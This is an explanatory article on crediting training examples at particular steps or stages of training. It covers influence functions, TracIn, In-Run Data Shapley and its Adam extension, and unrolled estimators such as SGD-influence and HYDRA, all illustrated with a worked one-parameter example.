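# Crediting training examples at particular steps or stages of training

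## What does it mean to credit a training example at one point in training?

Training-data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a machine learning model's behaviour. Researchers use these estimates to find mislabelled data, choose training data, and trace a particular prediction back to the texts or images that influenced it. Most methods give each example one score for the whole of training. A smaller group scores each use of an example separately, or scores an example's effect within one stage of training. The argument for this extra detail is that training changes a model in many small steps, and the same text may change it differently in the first hour than in the last.

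### How a training run proceeds

Training a model, such as a neural network, adjusts its parameters, a list of numbers denoted θ. A loss function ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an example z. For a language model, z is a stretch of text, and the loss is high when the model gave low probability to the words that came next.

The standard way to lower the loss is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the training program takes a small set of examples, the batch, and computes for each of them the gradient ∇ℓ, which points in the direction in which that example's loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

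θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (ηₜ / |Bₜ|) · Σ ∇ℓ(z, θₜ), where the sum runs over all z in Bₜ

Here Bₜ is the batch at step t, |Bₜ| is the number of examples in it, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move. Steps are counted from t = 0, and θ_T is the final model after T steps. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at some step. The test loss is the loss on one or more examples that were not used in training, and attribution methods most often try to explain this loss. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that developers of modern models almost always use AdamW, a relative of SGD that also carries running averages of past gradients from step to step. AdamW complicates the formulas, but each step still uses a particular batch.

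The following training run is small enough to work through by hand. The model has one parameter w, which starts at 0. An example with target y has loss (w − y)²/2, so its gradient is w − y. The learning rate is 0.5 and each batch holds one example, so every step moves w halfway to the current target. The run uses example A, with y = 2, then example B, with y = 0, then A again. The test loss is (w − 1)²/2.

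| Step | Example used | Gradient at that step | w afterwards | Test loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | 0 | 0.5 |
| First | A (y = 2) | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | B (y = 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Third | A (y = 2) | −1.5 | 1.25 | 0.03125 |

The order of the examples affects the outcome, even when the data is the same. If B comes first and the two uses of A follow, w goes 0, 1, 1.5, and the run ends with a test loss of 0.125, four times as high.

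### One score per example

The oldest way to make attribution precise is leave-one-out removal: train again without the example and see what changes. Take the test loss of the model trained without z and subtract the test loss of the original model. A positive difference means that z helped. (Papers disagree about the sign, so a "positive" score in one can mean the opposite in the next.)

Retraining once for every example is hopeless for a large dataset. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore brought over a shortcut from robust statistics, the influence function, which needs only the finished model. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, set out the derivation in a form that makes its assumptions easy to see. Suppose that training has found θ\*, the unique minimum of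 J(θ), the average loss over N training examples. Now give the example z a little extra weight ε. At the new minimum the gradient must again be zero:

∇J(θ) + (ε/N) · ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives the rate at which the minimum moves:

dθ/dε = −(1/N) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ\*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ\*. It describes how steeply the average loss rises as the parameters leave the minimum in each direction. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1, and the chain rule turns the shift in the parameters into a shift in the test loss:

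estimated change in test loss on removal = (1/N) · ∇ℓ(z_test, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ\*)

The formula compares the gradient of the training example with the gradient of the test example, and gives more weight to directions in which changing the parameters has little effect on the loss on the rest of the data. Koh and Liang tested it by retraining a logistic regression model that classifies handwritten digits, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

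The formula contains no t. Both gradients and the Hessian are computed at the finished model's parameters. Two identical copies of a text have the same gradient there, so they get the same score even if one came in the first batch and the other in the last. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses this as its main illustration of what influence functions miss. In the one-parameter run, A's gradient was −2 at its first use and −1.5 at its second, but the influence function would use A's gradient at the final w, which is −0.75.

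Under the assumptions of the derivation, a score doesn't need to account for timing. If the loss is strictly convex (a bowl with a single lowest point) and training reaches the bottom, the order of the data has no effect on where training ends. The loss in the one-parameter example is strictly convex, with its lowest point at w = 4/3 when A counts twice and B once. But three steps at a learning rate of 0.5 end at 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the order.

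Neural networks are further from these assumptions. Their loss has many minima, developers usually stop training before reaching any of them, and the Hessian often has no inverse. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual fix, which is to add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that it can be inverted. In practice, researchers also replace θ\* with the parameters they have. The formula can still rank examples usefully, but ignoring the order of examples now means assuming that order didn't affect the training run, which may be false.

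### Why order matters for language models

Language models are a hard case for two reasons. First, developers often train on each text only once. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a pretraining run of 100,000 steps, each with about 2.1 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The corpus held about 2.28 trillion tokens, so the run used roughly 9% of it and repeated no text. Each text in such a run has one place in the training order, and all later training acts on parameters that the text has already changed.

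Single-pass training is common but not universal. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) associates it mainly with early large language models and massive web corpora, and cites gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data. Chai and Xiong (2026) observe in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that pretraining increasingly repeats data because good text is running short relative to computing power. The recipe for Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, combines single-pass and repeated data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how it discards the lowest-quality web text and includes up to seven copies of the best.

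Order can still matter when training data is repeated, though. Chai and Xiong held the amount of unique data and the number of repeats fixed and changed only the arrangement. Replaying one portion of the corpus several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss on unseen text by up to 0.46 bits per byte. This result concerns whole corpora rather than any single text, but it is evidence against the idea that only the dataset's contents matter.

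The other reason is that developers train language models in stages, with different data in each. For the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, the base training consists of:

- pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly general text;
- midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering;
- a further 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents.

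Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning follow. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models describes a similar sequence in *K2-Horizon* (2026), where each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint. The largest model in that family was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in midtraining before any reinforcement learning. Both teams released intermediate checkpoints as well as final models. A method that scores examples by time can use these checkpoints, since it needs some record of the model at that time.

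Bae and colleagues explain why the influence function in particular fails when training has stages. Suppose a model trains first on dataset D₁ and then on D₂, and we want to know what an example in D₁ contributed. Applying the formula to the combined datasets assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, but the second stage may well have undone part of the first (known as catastrophic forgetting). The formula also cannot account for D₁ coming first.

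### The example-time pair

The remedy is to score example-time pairs instead of examples. An example-time pair is one training example together with one step at which the model was updated on it. An example that occurs in five batches forms five pairs, and each can have its own score. The one-parameter run has three pairs: A at the first step, B at the second and A at the third.

In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) argues for a unit of this kind, called a "realized occurrence". The same content can appear at different times, when the learner is in different states, and Rege treats these occurrences as causally distinct. In the table above, for example, A moved w by 1 at its first use but by only 0.75 at its second, because w was already closer to the target.

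A pair's score may describe its immediate credit, which is its share of the change in test loss at its own step. It may instead describe what remains of the pair's effect at the end of training. Researchers estimate this remaining effect by unrolling, which means following a small change through all the later updates.

### Skipping one use, a window of uses, or the whole example

Any claim about what remains of an example's effect at the end of training depends on a counterfactual, a comparison with a training run that did not happen. Researchers use several such comparisons, which can give different results.

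The narrowest is to skip one use. A second run starts from the same initial parameters and uses the same batches in the same order, except that z is left out of the batch at step t. The two runs are identical up to that step. After it, the same batches act on slightly different parameters, so every later gradient differs slightly too. The resulting change in the final model's test loss is the single-use removal effect, which Wang and colleagues call trajectory-specific leave-one-out. In the one-parameter example, skipping A's first use leaves w at 0 for one step, and B and the second use of A then follow as before.

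The broadest option is to remove the example altogether. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defines this for a fixed run, with the same starting point and the same batches, except that z is left out of every batch that contained it. The whole-example removal effect is the resulting change in the final model's test loss. In the one-parameter example, this leaves a run in which only B has any effect. Hara and colleagues named their quantity SGD-influence, but both Wang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues cite it as the origin of the single-use definition. The two definitions agree in a one-epoch run, because the example is used only once. Over several epochs they can differ, and the effect of skipping every use need not equal the sum of the effects of skipping each use alone, because skipping an early use changes the parameters on which the later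 ones act.

Removing an example can also mean, more loosely, deleting it from the dataset and retraining with new random initial parameters and newly shuffled batches. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the same dataset then yields a different model each time, so removing an example changes a distribution of models. In a small regression problem, they found an example whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. A question about one step has no clear meaning in this setting, because the example may come at any point after a reshuffle, so a score for an example at a particular time applies only to one particular run.

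An option between skipping one use of an example and skipping all of them is to skip every use within a limited stretch of training, or window. Lee, Smith and colleagues did this with a small two-layer network that learned the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat and a sparrow. Normally every batch contained all eight. In each rerun they left the dog out for 100 epochs, with a different starting point each time, and added up the change in another object's loss over those 100 epochs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, worked with language models. They took saved checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, trained each for 100 more steps on new data, and then repeated the 100 steps with some blocks of text missing. Both experiments measure the effect during the window or at its end. Measuring how much of it would last to the end of a full run would require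 continuing with the rest of the training.

All of these comparisons except the fresh retraining hold the later batches fixed. That is less natural in reinforcement learning, the late stage of both Olmo 3 and *K2-Horizon*, than with a fixed dataset, because the model trains on outputs it produces, and skipping one update may change them. Rege distinguishes replay, which reuses the recorded later data, from an intervention that lets the altered learner gather its own. With a fixed dataset, the later data are the same either way. Rege proves that replay cannot in general recover the effect of the intervention when the learner affects its data, and gives an example, with a learner that repeatedly chooses between options and observes rewards, in which the two effects have opposite signs.

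## How much did each example change the loss at the step where it was used?

The test loss moves by some amount at every step of training, and anyone with the parameters from before and after the step can measure the change. If the batch held a single example, the whole change belongs to that example. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built a method called TracIn on this observation. In its ideal form, an example's score is the sum of the drops in test loss over all the steps that used it:

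TracInIdeal(z, z_test) = Σ [ℓ(z_test, θₜ) − ℓ(z_test, θₜ₊₁)], where the sum runs over the steps t that used z

Each term is the immediate credit for one example at one step, and a positive credit means that the test loss fell at that step. Since each step uses exactly one example, the scores of all the examples add up to the total drop in test loss over the run.

In the one-parameter run, the credits are 0.5 for A's first use, −0.125 for B and 0.09375 for A's second use. They sum to 0.46875, the total drop in loss. A's total credit is 0.59375.

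### From loss changes to gradients

Real batches hold many examples, and Garima and colleagues saw "no obvious way" to divide a batch's loss change among its members. They divided an approximation instead. When a step is small, the change in test loss is close to the dot product of the test gradient and the change in the parameters. (A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.) SGD's parameter change is a sum of the gradients in the batch, so the approximate loss change is also a sum, with one term for each example:

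credit of z at step t ≈ (ηₜ / |Bₜ|) · ∇ℓ(z_test, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

The credit is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, because a step that lowers the loss on z then lowers the test loss too. TracIn sums this credit over all the steps that used z. To check the approximation, Garima and colleagues trained a 240,000-parameter network on handwritten digits and compared the predicted and actual loss changes at individual steps for 100 test images. The correlation was 0.978.

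Computing TracIn this way after the fact means replaying the whole run. The practical version, TracInCP, uses a handful of saved checkpoints and assumes that every example was used exactly once between one checkpoint and the next. When examples were ranked by their effect on their own loss, the first 20% of TracInCP's ranking contained over 80% of the deliberately mislabelled images, compared with under half for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer. An early checkpoint identified more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one identified more of the mislabelled trucks.

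TracInCP loses much of the information about timing, because it scores two examples used at opposite ends of the same interval at the same parameters. Garima and colleagues consider this partly an improvement, since another run would use the examples in a different order, but it makes the method less useful for finding out when an example mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The one-parameter run gives an extreme case when the final model (w = 1.25) is the only checkpoint. A's gradient there is −0.75 and the test gradient is 0.25, so A's score is −0.09375. This makes A look harmful, although both of its uses lowered the test loss. The score is negative because another use of A at w = 1.25 would raise the test loss.

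### Dividing a batch's effect fairly

TracIn's way of splitting a batch works only because the approximation is a plain sum. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, start from a general rule for dividing a joint result, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953. The rule needs a utility function U, which gives the result that any subset S of the N members would achieve. A member's value is its average marginal contribution, the amount by which U rises when the member joins a subset:

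φ(z) = (1/N) · Σₖ C(N−1, k−1)⁻¹ · Σ_S [U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S)]

Here k runs from 1 to N, S runs over all subsets of k−1 members other than z, and C(N−1, k−1) is the number of such subsets. The formula equals the average of what z adds when the members are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Suppose the first batch of the one-parameter run had held two copies of A. Each copy would move w by 0.5. One copy alone would lower the test loss from 0.5 to 0.125, and both together would lower it to 0. Whichever copy is added first lowers the loss by 0.375 and the other lowers it by 0.125, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25.

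The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Null player:** a member that never changes the utility of any subset gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two members that make the same difference to every subset get the same value.
- **Linearity:** if the utility is a weighted sum of two utilities, each member's value is the same weighted sum of its two values.
- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the utility of the full set.

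Researchers have applied the Shapley value to training data since 2019, usually defining U(S) as the performance of a model trained on S. This requires retraining on many subsets, which is practical only for very small models. It also gives an average over models trained on different subsets, rather than an example's contribution to one particular model.

### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid retraining by applying the Shapley value to one step at a time. The members are now the examples in the batch. For any subset S of the batch, they ask where the parameters would have gone if only S had contributed to the update:

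θₜ₊₁(S) = θₜ − (ηₜ / |Bₜ|) · Σ ∇ℓ(z, θₜ), where the sum runs over z in S

The utility of S is the resulting drop in test loss:

Uₜ(S) = ℓ(z_test, θₜ) − ℓ(z_test, θₜ₊₁(S))

(Their own formulas have the difference the other way round, which makes helpful examples negative. In their experiments, however, they treat negative values as harmful and remove the texts that have them, so the sign here matches how they use the scores.)

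A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 subsets, far too many to try at every step. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, removes the need. To first order, Uₜ(S) is a sum with one term per example. Adding z therefore contributes the same amount whichever subset it joins, and the average over subsets is that same amount:

first-order credit = (ηₜ / |Bₜ|) · ∇ℓ(z_test, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

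This is TracIn's formula again, now with a justification from the four axioms.

The second-order expansion also takes in the curvature of the test loss. Write αₜ for ηₜ/|Bₜ|, g_z for the gradient of z, G_S for the sum of the gradients in S, and H_test for the Hessian of the test loss at θₜ. Then:

Uₜ(S) ≈ αₜ · ∇ℓ(z_test, θₜ) · G_S − (αₜ²/2) · G_Sᵀ H_test G_S

Multiplying out the last term gives a contribution from each example on its own and one from every pair of examples in S. A pair's contribution appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Collecting everything that falls to z gives:

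second-order credit = αₜ · ∇ℓ(z_test, θₜ) · g_z − (αₜ²/2) · g_zᵀ H_test G_B

G_B is the sum over the whole batch, so the credit of z now depends on the other examples in the batch. If many of them are near-copies of z, G_B has a large component along z's gradient. If the curvature in that direction is positive, the correction is large and reduces each copy's credit. For the two copies of A, the first-order credits of 0.5 each add up to twice the loss reduction the pair achieved, and the correction of −0.25 brings each down to its exact Shapley value of 0.25.

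Finally, they add up z's credits over all the steps, counting zero for any step whose batch did not contain z. Because the Shapley value is linear, this total is the Shapley value for the summed utility U(S) = Σₜ Uₜ(S). The Shapley value is also efficient, so the exact values of all the examples sum to the run's total drop in test loss, as in ideal TracIn.

For the one-parameter run, where each batch holds one example and the test loss has a constant second derivative of 1, the calculation is short:

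| Use | Training gradient | Test gradient | First-order credit | Second-order correction | Actual drop in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first step | −2 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second step | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| A, third step | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 | −0.28125 | 0.09375 |
| Sum | | | 1.375 | −0.90625 | 0.46875 |

The second-order credits are exact here because the test loss is quadratic. The first-order credits are inaccurate because a learning rate of 0.5 makes each step very large. For example, B's first-order credit is zero even though B raised the loss.

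### Cost and accuracy on GPT-2

Language models are trained in much smaller steps. Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested the first- and second-order approximations on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) by drawing 20 random subsets from a batch and comparing the approximate loss change with the actual one. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the first-order error was generally below 10% and the second-order error below 4%. At 0.001, the figures were 5% and 2%. These averages exclude 20% of the cases as outliers, because a percentage error becomes enormous when the actual change is close to zero. In the version of the paper published in 2025, the first-order estimates had a rank correlation above 0.94 with the actual changes, and adding the second-order term brought no notable improvement.

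The published version also compares the credits themselves with Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orderings of the batch. The rank correlation was 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.0006, the highest used in the paper's training runs. It fell to 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.005, which is well above the usual range for pretraining. The first-order formula therefore seems good enough for ranking examples within a step, provided the model takes SGD steps.

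The formula calls for a separate gradient for every example, which ordinary training never computes. Training programs use backpropagation, a pass backwards through the network's layers that produces the gradient of the batch's total loss. Obtaining each example's gradient separately would take one pass per example. The "ghost dot-product" of Wang, Mittal and colleagues gets the dot products from a single pass:

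1. The training program adds the test example to the batch and runs backpropagation on the combined loss.
2. For each linear layer, the pass already produces two vectors per example: a, the layer's input, and b, the derivative of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output.
3. The example's gradient for that layer contains every product of an entry of a with an entry of b. The dot product of two such gradients simplifies to (a₁ · a₂)(b₁ · b₂).
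4. The program multiplies these two small dot products and adds the results over the layers.

In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each gradient has a million entries, but the method only handles vectors of length 1,000. Text has one pair of vectors per token, and the program sums over all pairs of tokens. It then reuses the stored vectors to compute the normal update, leaving out the test example so the model doesn't train on it. The second-order term needs another backward pass.

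On one GPU, ordinary training processed 76.2 examples per second, training with first-order credits 70.5, and training with second-order credits 34.4. When the credits were computed from separate gradients, the first- and second-order rates were only 4.2 and 1.8. (The paper's text reports a speed-up of more than 30 times over separate gradients, but these figures give 17 and 19.) The main practical restriction is that researchers have to choose the test examples before training starts. Otherwise, they have to use saved checkpoints, and Wang, Mittal and colleagues say it is unclear which ones to pick.

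### What Adam changes

The derivation assumes SGD, but Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models with AdamW and used the SGD formula as an approximation. Their accuracy tests don't measure any error from this substitution, because the utility they approximate is also defined by an SGD step.

Adam, on which AdamW is based, keeps two running averages for every parameter, m of the gradients and v of their squares. Its update is:

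θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · mₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This breaks the derivation in two places. Much of mₜ comes from earlier batches, so part of the loss change at a step isn't due to that step's examples at all. And since vₜ contains the square of the current gradient, the update is no longer a sum of separate contributions from the examples in the batch.

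Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, restore the sum by holding the averages from the previous step fixed. They expand the division by √vₜ around its previous value and drop the terms in which the example's gradient appears more than once. With the sign changed as before, this leaves:

credit of z ≈ ηₜ · ∇ℓ(z_test, θₜ) · [c₁ mₜ₋₁ + c₂ ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)] / Aₜ

Aₜ is the denominator from the previous step, and c₁ and c₂ are constants set by how quickly the averages discount old values. The term with c₂ is the usual dot product, except that each parameter has its own scale. The ghost method can compute this term.

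Ding and colleagues checked the approach against the loss changes from actual one-step Adam updates. The correlation was 0.999 for their Adam formula and 0.84 for the SGD stand-in (0.74 in the paper's introduction). The Adam formula's correlation stayed above 0.96 for learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.001. The fast ghost version correlated at 0.98 with the full formula, but only at 0.75 over the first ten steps, when Adam's updates are largest. Training GPT-2 while computing the credits ran at 95% of normal speed and used almost no extra memory.

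The Adam scores were also better at finding the source of a text. Ding and colleagues rewrote a training sentence from Wikipedia and checked where the original ranked among about 1,000 candidates. For close paraphrases, its average rank was 6.6 with the Adam scores and 150 with the SGD scores. For sentences that shared only the topic, the ranks were 69 and 233.

In another test, they fine-tuned a small language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, removed some of its 5,000 training examples, and retrained. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% gave 88.8% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for random removal and 85.6% for removing the highest-scoring 10%. When they removed 20%, removing the lowest-scoring examples beat random removal by only 0.35 percentage points, or about three of the 872 evaluation examples. They ran the same test with SGD scores but retrained those models with SGD too,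 so the results don't show which scores work better for a model trained with Adam.

The part of the formula with c₁ still has a weakness. It comes from earlier gradients and is the same for every example in the batch, so even an example with a gradient of zero would receive it, which violates the null-player axiom. This doesn't affect the ranking of examples within a batch, but it does affect comparisons between uses at different steps, because the shared amount changes from step to step. An example's later effect, through the running average, is also credited to whichever examples come next.

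### What the later steps would have done

A more basic objection applies to all of these methods, whatever the optimizer. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that most definitions of influence involve changing the training set, whereas TracIn keeps it fixed and follows the parameters over time. In-Run Data Shapley considers subsets, but only within a step. Each Uₜ(S) starts from θₜ, the parameters that the full batches produced, even if S leaves out examples that helped to produce them, so the method doesn't account for how removing an example would change later steps.

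In the one-parameter run, the summed utility U(S) differs from the loss change of an entire run that uses only S, which is how Wang, Mittal and colleagues describe it. For S = {A}, the sum is 0.5 + 0.09375 = 0.59375. No run could lower the test loss by that much, because it starts at 0.5 and cannot go below zero. Training on A alone takes w to 1 and then to 1.5, which lowers the test loss by 0.375, compared with 0.46875 when B is included. B therefore improved the final model, despite being the only example with a negative credit, because it pulled w back before A's second use could push it too far.

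They reply in the published version that their target is this particular run. They argue that when U describes a single run, it depends on the sequence of batches, not just the set of examples, and that extending the Shapley axioms to sequences is not straightforward. Earlier work avoided this difficulty by averaging over all possible runs, but someone trying to explain a deployed model wants to know about that model. They also note that retraining gives unstable scores when training involves randomness, but they accept that retraining is better for judging what data contributes to the learning process in general.

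That is a good reason not to average over runs, but it doesn't settle the objection, because the single-use removal effect also concerns one particular run and still lets the later steps respond. The axioms don't settle it either, because they guarantee a fair division of whatever U measures, and the researcher chooses U. In *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) raise a similar concern that the many decisions practitioners have to make threaten the fairness of Shapley values for data in general.

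Removal can understate influence, as Garima and colleagues argue, because deleting one of several copies of an example may change almost nothing even if the copies matter a great deal together. In the batch with two copies of A, the copies jointly lower the loss by 0.5. Leaving out either one reduces that drop by only 0.125, while immediate credits account for all of it.

An immediate credit is best read as a record of about how much an example raised or lowered the test loss at one step of a particular run, given the parameters at that step. These credits can also help in training other models. Wang, Mittal and colleagues scored the texts used in 20,000 steps of GPT-2 training, removed the roughly 16% with negative scores, and trained a new model on the rest. It reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original. The removed texts included strings of meaningless numbers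 and documents containing only blank space, which are likely to be bad for any run. They also included some normal-looking texts, probably because these differed from the test data. Wang, Mittal and colleagues also report large differences between early and late credits, which need more careful interpretation. A's credit was 0.5 at its first use and 0.09375 at its second, largely because there was more loss to remove at the first, and neither number measures how much of the gain remained at the end of training.

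## How much of that effect survives to the end of training?

The one-parameter run is short enough to repeat with each use skipped in turn, which gives the single-use removal effects directly:

| Use skipped | w at the start and after each step | Final test loss | Single-use removal effect | Immediate credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 0.5, 1.25 | 0.03125 | | |
| A, first step | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −0.03125 | 0.5 |
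| B, second step | 0, 1, 1, 1.5 | 0.125 | +0.09375 | −0.125 |
| A, third step | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | +0.09375 | 0.09375 |

A positive removal effect means the final model is worse without that use. A's first use has by far the largest immediate credit, yet the run ends slightly better without it. B shows the reverse. Immediate credit and removal effect agree only for the last step, because no later update can change the result.

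The later updates partly make up for the skipped one because their gradients depend on w. If the run skips A's first use, w is 0 instead of 0.5 when A is used again, so A's gradient is −2 instead of −1.5 and the second use moves w further. Skipping the first use initially lowers w by 1. B's update halves that difference and A's second update halves it again, leaving a difference of 0.25 at the end. That 0.25 carried the original run past the test target of 1.

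Repeating a large run for every use of every example is impractical, so researchers estimate the removal effect by unrolling.

### Following a small change through the later updates

Suppose a run uses example z at step t. With αₜ = ηₜ/|Bₜ| as before, reduce z's part in that one update by a fraction ε:

θₜ₊₁(ε) = θₜ − αₜ · [Σ ∇ℓ(z′, θₜ) − ε · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)], where the sum runs over all z′ in Bₜ

At ε = 0 this is the original run, and at ε = 1 it skips z. The rate at which the parameters change with ε, just after the step, is:

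dθₜ₊₁/dε = αₜ · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

Every later step k uses its original batch, but at slightly shifted parameters, so the batch's gradient shifts too. The Hessian Hₖ of the average loss on batch k gives the size of that shift. Differentiating the SGD update gives:

dθₖ₊₁/dε = dθₖ/dε − ηₖ Hₖ · dθₖ/dε = (I − ηₖHₖ) · dθₖ/dε

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Write Pₖ for I − ηₖHₖ. Multiplying by one such matrix for each later step gives the change in the final parameters, and a dot product with the final test gradient turns this into a change in the test loss:

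estimated removal effect = αₜ · ∇ℓ(z_test, θ_T)ᵀ · P_(T−1) ⋯ Pₜ₊₂ Pₜ₊₁ · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

Unlike immediate credit, this formula uses the test gradient of the final model, after passing z's gradient through every later update.

The matrices Pₖ determine how much of the change survives. Along a direction in which the batch loss has curvature c, one step multiplies the change by 1 − ηc. If ηc is 0.001 throughout, about 37% of the change remains after 1,000 steps and 0.0045% after 10,000. If the curvature is zero, all of the change remains. Neural networks also have directions of negative curvature, where the change grows. If ηc were −0.001 throughout, the change would be about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 steps.

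Wang and colleagues, who introduced the name trajectory-specific leave-one-out, show that the ordinary influence function averages this formula over the steps at which z could enter, assuming that the model hardly changed during training. Suppose that z was equally likely to enter at any of the T steps, that the learning rate was constant, and that every gradient and Hessian equalled its value at the end of training. Averaging the unrolled estimate over the possible steps then gives a geometric series, η · [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …], divided by T. For positive curvature and small steps, the series sums to H⁻¹, which is the matrix in the influence function.

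### Why an estimate can have the wrong sign

In the one-parameter run every Pₖ is 0.5 and the final test gradient is 0.25, so the estimates are:

| Use skipped | Change in w at its own step | Factor from later steps | Change in final w | Estimated effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first step | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.0625 | −0.03125 |
| B, second step | +0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.0625 | +0.09375 |
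| A, third step | −0.75 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.1875 | +0.09375 |

The unrolled changes in w are all correct because the training losses are quadratic. The error comes from the last part of the calculation, which approximates the test loss by a straight line with the slope at w = 1.25. That slope is positive, so the approximation predicts that any decrease in w will lower the loss. A small decrease does, but skipping A's last use moves w to 0.5, past the minimum at 1, where the loss is higher than it was at 1.25. Adding the second-order term, half the square of the change in w, makes all three estimates exact.

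A language model's batch contains many texts, so one text moves the parameters far less than this, and the straight-line approximation should usually be more accurate. The example still shows two separate approximations, one for how the parameters change and one for how that change affects the test loss. Testing one gives little evidence about whether the other is accurate.

### SGD-influence and HYDRA

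Hara and colleagues derived the unrolled formula in 2019 as an estimator of SGD-influence. To use it, they save the parameters, learning rate η and list of examples at every step, then retrace the run backwards. They start with u, the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters. At each step they take the dot product of u with the gradient of every example in the batch, then replace u with u − ηHu, where H is the Hessian, and move to the previous step. A single backward sweep scores every use of every example for one test loss. They don't need to form the full Hessian, because they can compute Hu directly with about as much computation as a gradient takes.

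When an example occurs in several epochs, Hara and colleagues estimate the effect of each use and add the results. The sum only approximates the effect of removing the example entirely, even when the estimated parameter change for each use is correct. In the one-parameter run, the estimated effects on w of skipping each use of A are −0.25 and −0.75, a total of −1. Skipping both uses leaves w at 0, a change of −1.25. The totals differ because the first estimate is made with the second use still in place, and the second use halves the difference caused by skipping the first. Skipping both raises the test loss by 0.46875, while the effects of skipping each use alone sum to 0.0625.

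They tested the estimator on sets of 200 training examples drawn from census records, newsgroup posts and handwritten digits. For each example, they reran training without it and multiplied the resulting change in the parameters by the final validation gradient. They then compared the ranking of these values with the estimator's ranking using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. The average tau was between 0.93 and 0.95 for logistic regression. For a small neural network it was 0.75 on the census data and 0.45 on the other two, against 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 for the influence function. Because they did not compare the estimates with the actual change in loss, the test covers the first approximation and could not have caught the kind of sign error that affects A's last use.

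Hara and colleagues also retrained image classifiers after removing the examples that their method identified as harmful, and the error rate fell. Retracing only the last of 20 epochs worked about as well as retracing all of them, and would save most of the storage. But in the main experiment they left the examples out only during the last epoch of retraining, which favours retracing only that epoch, so the result doesn't show that the earlier epochs are unimportant.

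The full method requires a Hessian product at every step. *HYDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids these products by setting the Hessian of the training examples' losses to zero. It differentiates the final test loss with respect to an example's weight in the training loss and carries the derivative forwards through training instead of backwards. Its formulas also cover momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each update. On a server with two GPUs, following 20,000 examples through one epoch took about three minutes, compared with 49 hours when the Hessian was kept.

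Chen, Li and colleagues compared scores computed without the Hessian to scores from the full derivative, using a network with 61,706 parameters trained for 200 epochs on pictures of clothing. After 100 epochs, the scores without the Hessian had a rank correlation of 0.986 with the full ones and the wrong sign in 1.4% of cases. For influence functions, the figures were 0.820 and 13%. This comparison measures the error from dropping the Hessian, not agreement with retraining. In a separate test that did involve retraining, they gave random labels to 80% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, discarded the 80% with the lowest scores, and trained again. Accuracy was 72% with their scores, 42% with influence functions and 31% with no filtering.

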